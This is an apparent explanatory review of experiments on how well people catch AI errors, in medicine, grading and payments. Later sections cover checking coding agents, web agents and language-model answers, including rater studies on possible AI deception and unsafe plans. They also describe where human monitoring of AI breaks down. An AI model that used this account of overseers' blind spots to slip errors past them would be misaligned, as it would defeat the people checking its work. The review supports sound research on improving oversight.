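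An average would hide this. If 90 per cent of an AI's predictions were as good as the best in the study and 10 per cent as bad as the worst, the average improvement would be roughly 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110 = 43 per cent. A hospital that saw only that figure would probably buy the system, without learning that in one case in ten, nurses using it could no longer tell an emergency from a routine case.

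The algorithm did poorly on cases that participants without AI found easy. Participants could in principle have relied on it for some patients and on their own judgment for others, but they could not reliably tell when it was right.

The annotations helped little, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

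The study is large, but 97 per cent of the participants were students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how professionals differ. Participants rated their concern about past cases and did not treat anyone. The researchers chose the cases to be challenging, so the percentages do not predict how often staff on a ward would make mistakes.

A payments company could use the same method if its agent gave each payment a fraud score. Testers would include frauds that the agent scores at 95, 50 and 5 per cent, along with honest payments at the same scores. Clerks would judge them with the score either visible or hidden. If clerks catch nine in ten of the low-scored frauds without the score but only three in ten with it, the score has made them worse at catching the frauds the agent misses. The engineers warn against fixing only the cases that failed, because no test can cover every way a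 system can go wrong. They recommend helping people recognise and recover from failures nobody predicted.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

A nurse who follows a wrong prediction might follow a colleague's wrong advice just as readily. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) compared how 1,339 Greek teachers responded to wrong advice from an AI system and from a colleague. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with five answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was too harsh for some students, who had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, who had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system.

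The researchers then measured how far the teacher's own grade was from the deserved one. A teacher who raised the 5 to a 6 when the student deserved an 8 had a gap of 2 points.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points if the grade was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labelled as the AI's. The difference of 0.20 points is 14 per cent of the gap under the human label. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

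Most of the failure to correct the harsh grade was unrelated to AI. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points, so even teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the grade closed only about half of that gap on average. Nobody graded the same exercise without a proposed grade, so the experiment measures the effect of the label, not of receiving advice. The average gap also does not show whether fewer teachers corrected the AI's grade or whether they corrected it by less.

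Goulas and colleagues think that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73 per cent of the AI label's effect on harsh grades. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying that choice. Goulas and colleagues also explain the harsh scenario by assuming that the AI label raised the grader's perceived ability, which contradicts their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both scenarios.

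The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and little effect on the others. Some of these differences are uncertain, so they do not justify keeping technically confident people out of oversight jobs, but they suggest that a company should not assume such people will be better at oversight.

The survey took about seven minutes, and no real student's grade depended on it. The marked answers made the right grade easy to work out, so the experiment is better evidence of whether teachers will overrule a wrong grade than of whether they can find a hidden error.

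The finding about harsh and lenient errors is probably the most useful for a payments office. An agent may look careful when it wrongly withholds €500 because it thinks some goods arrived damaged, but it looks careless when it overpays by €500. If clerks resemble the teachers, they will challenge the agent less when it withholds money. Testers should plant errors of both kinds and report the catch rate for each.

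### A heart-sound classifier that gets worse

An AI system that has worked well for months can start to fail, for instance because of a technical fault or a change in its data. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated such a decline. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI.

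The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its answers so that it was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

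Half the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. These first answers served as an unaided baseline and did not become significantly less accurate over the 40 recordings.

With the AI's advice, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, and participants agreed with it 42 per cent of the time.

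After the experiment, six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Schlicker and colleagues describe no feedback after each recording, so participants could detect the decline only by comparing the AI's answers with their own judgement, and they seem to have doubted their own judgement first. In the group that answered before seeing the advice, confidence in those first answers had fallen by the third block, although their accuracy had not. Trust in the AI did not fall clearly until the fourth block.

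Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The first is that the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the human alone. In the first block, participants failed the first standard, scoring 81 per cent against the AI's 90. In the other three blocks, they failed the second by doing worse with the AI than without it. To meet both standards throughout, they would have had to defer to the AI while it worked, notice when it began to fail, and then stop deferring to it.

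The trial has clear limitations. All participants completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The last block combined AI errors with mismatched pictures, so the trial can't separate their effects. Participants had no patient to examine and very little other information. A real fault might also be subtler than a fall from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and so harder to notice.

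A hospital or developer that tracks thousands of cases may be better able to detect this kind of decline than a physician who sees one patient at a time. A payments clerk may have the same difficulty as the physician. If an agent starts to misread one supplier's invoices, each payment may look plausible to the clerk, but a weekly count of corrected payments would show a sudden rise.

### Committing to an answer first

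Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves. The aim is for people to reconsider their own judgement when they see the AI's answer, without simply adopting it. Schlicker and colleagues had reason to expect a benefit, because Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, and de Jong and colleagues (2025) had reported the same for a version that gives people partial explanations.

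Requiring participants to answer before seeing the AI's answer did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who had to answer first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. But each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The trial is reasonable evidence that answering first gave no large benefit under these conditions, and weak evidence that it did harm.

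This is probably because forcing makes people form a judgement but does not make them keep it. Suppose a clerk works out that the company owes a supplier €8,000, and then the agent shows €10,000. The clerk could check the payment history, or assume that the agent knows about a delivery the clerk has missed. If the clerk assumes this, the extra work has achieved nothing. The company could require clerks to reopen the order whenever they disagree with the agent, but it would have to test whether that works better.

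Forcing also takes time. One extra minute for each of 400 payments adds up to six hours and 40 minutes, so a company could probably use forcing only for large or unusual payments. People who keep making their own judgements may also keep their skills, a benefit that a short trial cannot detect.

Forcing can be useful in a pilot study even if it doesn't improve decisions. If testers record the clerk's answer both before and after the clerk sees the agent's, they can distinguish a clerk who never saw the error from one who saw it but deferred to the agent. Testers also need a comparison group, as they do with probe questions, because answering first may change what clerks do next.

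### Explanations and training

The annotations in the nurse study had little effect, but explanations have helped elsewhere. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. One group worked without AI, and the others received one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, a large language model. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and kept the model's own mistakes rather than planting errors.

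| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the first |
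| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning clearly improved the radiologists' accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped them identify and correct the model's errors, but the last column gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for whether the model was right. That advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but that comparison leaves out cases in which the format could have made a bigger difference.

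The rates for wrong advice also depend on very few cases. GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, while the first diagnosis on its list of five was wrong in seven. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without AI. Even so, radiologists who received a single diagnosis, with or without the reasoning, avoided the model's wrong answer at least about 70 per cent of the time, a much better result than Dratsch and colleagues found with mammograms.

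Whether an explanation helps may depend on how easily people can check it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the system. If the agent writes, "The full €10,000 is due because we have paid nothing towards this order", the clerk can open the payment history and find Monday's deposit. An explanation such as "Confidence 97 per cent, based on 14 features of the invoice" gives the clerk nothing to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify, and that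 explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

There is little evidence on the effect of training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial that compared physicians who received some wrong recommendations with physicians who received only correct ones. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, a secondary source, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent and the other group scored 14 points lower. Both groups had AI advice and only its quality differed, so the newsletter is wrong to attribute the gap to AI exposure. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that training is useless, but it suggests that training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice.

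A related remedy is to tell people how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes telling physicians the model's overall accuracy and marking each case with a colour-coded confidence signal. The heart-sound trial suggests a risk in stating overall accuracy, because participants knew the AI's stated accuracy was 96 per cent, which may have made them slower to doubt it when it failed. Confidence signals help only if the system is usually less confident when it is wrong.

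The teacher experiment has also led to a training programme, which Megalokonomou's team is still developing. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), she says that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training should show them how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. A payments company could apply the idea by showing clerks the planted errors they approved in a first trial, then testing them on different errors a month later. It should also test a group of clerks who had no such training, because practice alone may improve results on a second attempt.

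### When professionals ignore good advice

An overseer can also do harm by rejecting correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, but seeing its results reduced the cardiologists' error rate only slightly. Most of their mistakes were on a less obvious form of the disease and persisted even when the AI indicated the right diagnosis. The AI did make their reporting faster and more consistent.

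Testing these cardiologists only with wrong advice would have made their reluctance to change their minds look like good oversight. A pilot study must therefore also include correct advice that surprises the overseer. For the payments clerk, this could be an unusually large invoice that the agent correctly approves because the supplier has delivered a year's stock at once.

Both kinds of mistake affect whether AI advice helps overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy well below the level without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) summarises further trials with mixed results. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians'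 reasoning, although the model did well alone. In a later trial, physicians improved modestly. The paper also mentions work suggesting that the benefits may be larger when physicians are trained in AI or use it collaboratively.

### When the system acts by itself

These experiments show well how much people depend on wrong advice, especially when they include a group without AI. They are less informative about a clerk who supervises an agent all day, partly because they are short. Nurses judged ten cases, and teachers judged one. In Spatola's own research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and this reliance later made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. A trial lasting one afternoon could miss most of that effect.

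The AI in these experiments was also wrong unusually often. Half of its answers in the heart-sound trial were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 test suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Errors are rarer in ordinary work, so clerks will probably miss a larger share of them there because of the low-prevalence effect.

Physicians could be more or less careful with AI advice in real practice than in an experiment. A physician with a patient in the room can ask questions, order another test and call a colleague, and has much more reason to be careful because the consequences are real. The same physician may also be tired and have other patients waiting. Laboratory results alone can't show which influence will be stronger.

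The largest difference is that every professional in these experiments was in the loop, so nothing happened until they gave a diagnosis, a grade or a rating. A clerk on the loop cannot safely delay deciding on a doubtful invoice, because the agent pays it unless the clerk intervenes.

Testers could measure this difference directly by giving two groups of clerks the same payments with the same planted errors. In one group, the agent recommends a decision and waits for the clerk to enter it. In the other, the agent pays after 30 minutes unless the clerk intervenes. If the first group stops 16 of 20 faulty payments and the second stops 11, advice experiments would overstate how well the clerks oversee the agent. The testers should also count how many correct payments each group delays, because delay is a drawback of waiting for the clerk.

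## Experiments with people checking AI agents and language models

Unlike a radiologist, who can look at the X-ray behind a suggested diagnosis, a person checking an AI agent's work often has only the finished result and a record of the agent's steps, and has to decide what to test. Recent experiments have studied this kind of checking with programmers, paid raters and office workers.

### Code that passes its checks

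For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they checked less once a system had done well, and one read an agent's work closely only when something failed. The researchers therefore designed an experiment to compare errors that cause a visible failure with errors that do not.

Thirty-six people who knew basic Python used a coding agent to write six short functions. Before handing in each function, they had to run automatic checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functionality. Two of the six functions were correct, two had a silent defect that the checks did not detect, and two had an obvious fault that made the checks fail and produced a comment pointing to the problem. Participants completed one function of each kind, saw how their three solutions had performed, and then completed three more.

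One function was supposed to total a gym member's bill, but it ignored refunds. Entering a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would reveal the error, because the function would return 50 instead of 0. The error would not show up if someone only reran the supplied example.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. The rate varied greatly between tasks:

| What the function did | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (1–5) | Average time (minutes) |
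|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalled bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |
| Merged duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Built a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Reported the status of machines | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Listed who attended each class | Left out members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
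| Merged overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |

Beginner programmers resolved 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true in a payments office, a clerk who knows how suppliers bill will oversee the agent better than one who has only used it for a long time.

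A third of the functions were correct, but the main results don't include a false-alarm rate, so they don't show whether the people who caught more defects also changed more of the correct functions.

### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things that people often call oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to check, such as reading the code or running a test. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and correct the error. For example, a clerk who feels thorough and opens four documents for every payment can still approve a fraudulent one.

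Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had resolved the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left it in place, they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Confidence remained high in the second round, after they had seen that some of their earlier solutions were wrong.

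Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who generally gave low ones. A company could therefore learn something when a clerk reports being less thorough than usual, but it could not use such ratings to choose between clerks. Participants gave the ratings at the end of each task, so finding a defect may also have made them feel more thorough.

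Participants showed behavioural oversight, meaning they did more than the compulsory check, in 65 of the 71 tasks (92 per cent). They resolved only 39 per cent of the defects, so a record of their activity would have made oversight look much more effective than it was.

### Where the checking broke down

To find out what went wrong, Dissanayake and colleagues traced each of the 71 tasks through the participants' messages, tests and edits. The last column of the table below gives an equivalent for the payments clerk.

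| How the checking ended | Tasks | In the payments office |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied check alone | 6 | The clerk sees "invoice matches order" and approves |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 | The clerk asks the agent whether the payment is correct |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the actual one | 5 | The clerk looks for a duplicate invoice and misses the new bank account |
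| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | The clerk sees the new account and takes it for a routine change |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | The clerk rejects the payment but leaves the new account in the supplier's record |
| Resolved the defect | 28 | The clerk stops the payment and restores the record |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested for any specific problem. Many asked the agent to check its own code or ran the supplied example again. Asking the agent for tests can help, but only if the person understands what the tests leave out. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not mix capital and small letters, tried one that did, and found the defect.

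These results suggest that telling clerks to "check more carefully" would achieve little, because most people in the experiment were already checking. Clerks would probably benefit more from learning to ask what would have to be true for a payment to be wrong, and then looking for that.

Participants resolved 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. When they had produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They did not check more often in the second round. Their tests seemed to become better targeted, but that change was not statistically significant.

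Seeing the first-round results may have caused the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Practice could also have caused it, because no group did both rounds without seeing results. In a pilot study, showing clerks their results halfway through is a form of training, so testers should not present the average of the two halves as the catch rate of untrained clerks.

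### Time, eyes and heart

Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that measured heart and breathing rates. Neither device's data reliably showed who would resolve a defect, but time on the task did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the ones they did not.

The eye data show that such measures can easily mislead. Overall, people's eyes came to rest on something (a fixation) 147 times a minute in tasks they resolved and 167 times a minute in the others, which could be misread as evidence that a steadier gaze means better checking. But the 16 people who had one success and one failure made about seven more fixations a minute in the task they resolved, so the overall difference must have come largely from differences between people. An average over a whole task also does not show whether someone looked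 at the faulty line at the right moment. Heart and breathing measures mostly reflected people calming down over the session.

Time was probably the better indicator because constructing a test and interpreting its result take time. People who resolved a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62 per cent compared with 43 per cent), which is consistent with reading and thinking. But people who found a defect also needed time to fix it, so part of the five-minute difference is a result of finding the defect. The table of tasks shows another limit of time as an indicator, since participants spent longer on the class-times function, where one person in 12 succeeded, than on the billing function, where nine did.

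Review time is therefore useful mainly for comparing similar cases. If a clerk usually spends two minutes on an invoice from a new supplier but approves one after five seconds, the company has reason to check that invoice again. Requiring clerks to spend at least two minutes on every invoice would only teach them to wait before approving it.

### After a visible failure

Seeing the agent fail might make people more careful with its next piece of work. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks. When they had completed a correct function in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues think a failure may prompt people to check closely for a short time, and that a single success may be enough to end this.

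That would be an important finding, but the numbers are very small. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Even if all the tasks were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would overlap, running from about 29 to 71 per cent for the first group and from almost 0 to 41 per cent for the second. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty.

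The paper gives a success rate of 40 per cent for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the successes in its two groups add up to 13. Participants resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so there was no lasting benefit overall.

An obvious error planted just before a subtle one may help the clerk catch the subtle one. Testers can guard against this effect, even if they don't know how large it is, by varying the spacing between planted errors and recording what came before each one.

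### Assistance that brings the AI's mistakes with it

When people cannot evaluate an answer alone, they can be given help from an AI. The study by Shi and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its misleading overall accuracy, is the largest test of this idea covered here. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone, and plans that might be unsafe. Three raters judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer became the committee's answer.

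Some raters worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from a language model, in random order, each with a short reason. Raters in a third condition saw the question divided into parts. The model filled in the parts where its confidence was high, and the rater could edit these and answer the rest.

With the candidate answers, committee accuracy changed only from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. For every 1,000 items, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

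| | Correct when the model was right (653 items) | Correct when the model was wrong (347 items) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The committees gained 48 correct answers on items the model got right and lost 56 on items it got wrong, where an overseer is most useful. With the divided questions, overall accuracy rose slightly to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

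Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational and do not show that the assistance caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no records showing that they assigned raters at random, so one condition may have attracted more careful raters than another. They also tested each kind of assistance with a different model, so they cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Finally, "the model was wrong" refers to an answer the model gave separately, which may differ from what the rater saw on the screen.

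In some cases, the candidate the model ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right. Among raters who picked a listed candidate in these cases, only 11 per cent chose the right one in a set of conversations about deception, and 16 per cent did in a set about people's preferences. Picking at random from three candidates would have succeeded about a third of the time. The raters did not know which candidate the model ranked first, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. Whatever led the model to rank the wrong answer first, perhaps a plausible reason, seems to have led people to choose it too.

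The results for unsafe plans are a particular concern. Unaided committees recognised 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 and 84.9 per cent with the two kinds of assistance. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance, so in signal detection terms, the assisted raters may have become more reluctant to object, not just less able to see the danger.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), found a less harmful pattern. People saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct and a non-significant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. The two studies disagree on whether assistance makes people worse at catching an AI's errors, but neither found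 that it clearly makes them better.

Xu and colleagues also divided questions into parts, which helped with some factual and reading tasks. On three sets of questions about deception, people who used this method got none right. The researchers think the parts covered a conversation's topic but not whether the AI was being deceptive. A payments company could make the same mistake by asking one clerk to confirm the amount, another the order number and a third the delivery date. All three could answer correctly without anyone asking why the bank account had changed.

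Another idea is to send people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. This could have helped a lot in Shi's study, where the unaided committee was right and the model was wrong on 12.7 per cent of all items, but the confidence scores did not identify those items well enough. Across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, even the best rule for choosing between the human and the AI answer was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

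Shi and colleagues report two problems in their data, both of which they corrected. One set of questions initially had about seven unaided answers per item but only three assisted ones. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three, so assistance looked harmful when it was not. On another set, the software discarded 26 per cent of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded hardly any from raters who worked on the divided questions. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no ethics review or explicit consent procedure. A company testing its own employees should have both.

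### Twenty minutes of research

People might catch more errors if they had time to look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants rated how likely each answer was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received research questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

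Participants ended up with 74 per cent of the answers right, or 73 per cent if they had the research questions, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so a person who accepted all of its answers without research would have done at least as well as participants who spent about 16 hours on the task.

The participants may still have caught some wrong answers. Someone who correctly rejects four wrong answers and mistakenly rejects four right ones judges 36 of the 48 answers correctly, the same score as someone who accepts them all. Recchia and colleagues do not report correct and mistaken rejections separately, so their study gives no catch rate.

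Participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer after the research, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research helped participants somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants took a lack of contradictory information as support for the answer, including one who wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

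Part of the increase may have been reasonable. Suppose a clerk believes that the agent is right 75 per cent of the time, and that a search would uncover three in ten of its mistakes without ever raising a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the agent is right rises to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.81

The clerk should then be slightly more confident, even when the agent is wrong and the search missed the error. The clerk goes wrong by treating a weak search as a strong one and moving from 75 to 95 per cent confidence. Testers can detect this by grouping the clerk's judgements by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

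The research questions from GPT-4 probably did little to improve the search. When an answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of the questions would have led a non-expert towards the right one. A clerk who asks the agent what to check has the same problem, because an agent that missed a credit note is unlikely to suggest looking for one.

Another kind of help looked more promising in a preliminary experiment with 192 people, half of whom read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in a longer version of *Confirmation bias*, report that this improved accuracy where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The two versions of the paper name different models for this experiment, so it is unclear how capable the AI was. In a payments office, the agent could give its best case for and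 against approving each large payment, and testers could measure whether clerks then catch more errors.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to correct answers, compared with 5.6 in the others. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. The longer conversations could also have been about harder questions. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage of working together will shrink as models learn facts that previously only people knew.

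### Better screens for checking an agent

An agent that browses the web can leave a record of dozens of steps, with text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how to present such a record, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The experiments used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser while the user watches or does something else.

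In the first experiment, participants used the original screen. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. This happened six times, and participants noticed the estimate in three of them. Some also missed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family lived out of state. Participants found the record long, repetitive and difficult to return to after a break.

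The researchers then tried three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph linking its claims to screenshots, and a *specification* listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the paragraph and 65 per cent with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants' comments give the ranking some support, since people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a reasonable process can still include a mistaken step.

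For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new screen around the specification. The screen marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the evidence in the record. Each participant checked four answers on the new screen and four on a version of the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
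| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The first two rows, which follow from the paper's accuracy figures, show that participants caught exactly as many errors on the new screen as on the old one. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants may have caught errors faster, but the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero. They were also more confident when they missed an error, which is worrying, although the interval for that increase only just excludes zero.

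The green ticks on the new screen may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the record wrongly stated that the agent had met it. A payments screen could similarly show "bank account confirmed" because the agent had found the account number on the invoice. It would be safer to show a tick only when the confirmation comes from a separate source, such as a call to the supplier on a number the company already had.

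Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have made the results for the two screens more similar, and people would not check an agent this way if it was supposed to save them work.

Newer tools are designed to pick out the decisions a person should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that groups the evidence in an agent's record by what the agent did, so that a second AI system can point out decisions the user should verify. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, and the second system saw only what came before the objection. For all eight models tested, the method raised the share of sessions in which the second system pointed to at least one relevant piece of evidence, to between 37 and 61 per cent.

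Sun and colleagues tested AI models and presented five case studies, but they did not measure whether people who received these reports caught more errors. The experiment with people by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows why that measurement is necessary. Suppose a report flags 60 of an agent's 100 mistakes, and clerks come to rely on it, so they catch 80 per cent of the flagged mistakes but only 10 per cent of the others. They would catch 52 mistakes, 48 flagged and 4 unflagged. If they caught 50 without the report, it has hardly helped, even though it flags most mistakes. Testers should therefore count flagged and unflagged errors separately.

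### Why a catch rate does not carry over to another job

These experiments produced catch rates from 8 to 75 per cent, and it is tempting to look for the one closest to a given job. But the studies counted different things:

| Study | People | Work they checked | What counted as catching an error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Short Python functions | Finding and fixing the defect | 39% (8–75% by task) |
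| Shi and colleagues | 416 paid raters | Questions on facts, deception and safety | A committee of three giving the right answer | 36–37% unaided, 21–22% assisted |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third experiment | 12 technology employees | Answers found on the web | Answering "no" when asked if the result was correct | 54% with either screen |
| Recchia and colleagues | 106 freelancers | Questions on law, surgery and Lojban | Not reported separately | Not reported |

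The programmers had to repair the fault, while the technology employees only had to say that something was wrong. An employee who rejected a web answer for the wrong reason still counted as correct. The employees' success rate would probably have been lower if they had also needed to supply the right answer.

The checkers also differed in how easily they could find out the truth. A programmer can run a test and get a result in seconds. A freelancer with a question about surgery may read for 20 minutes and still be unable to tell which of two explanations is right. The payments clerk falls in between, because the payment history shows whether a deposit went out, but only the supplier can confirm a new bank account.

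Errors in these experiments were far more common than they would be in most offices. Four of the six functions were faulty at first, half of the web answers were wrong, and the language models were wrong on about a quarter to a third of the questions. The same people would probably catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rarer, because of the low-prevalence effect.

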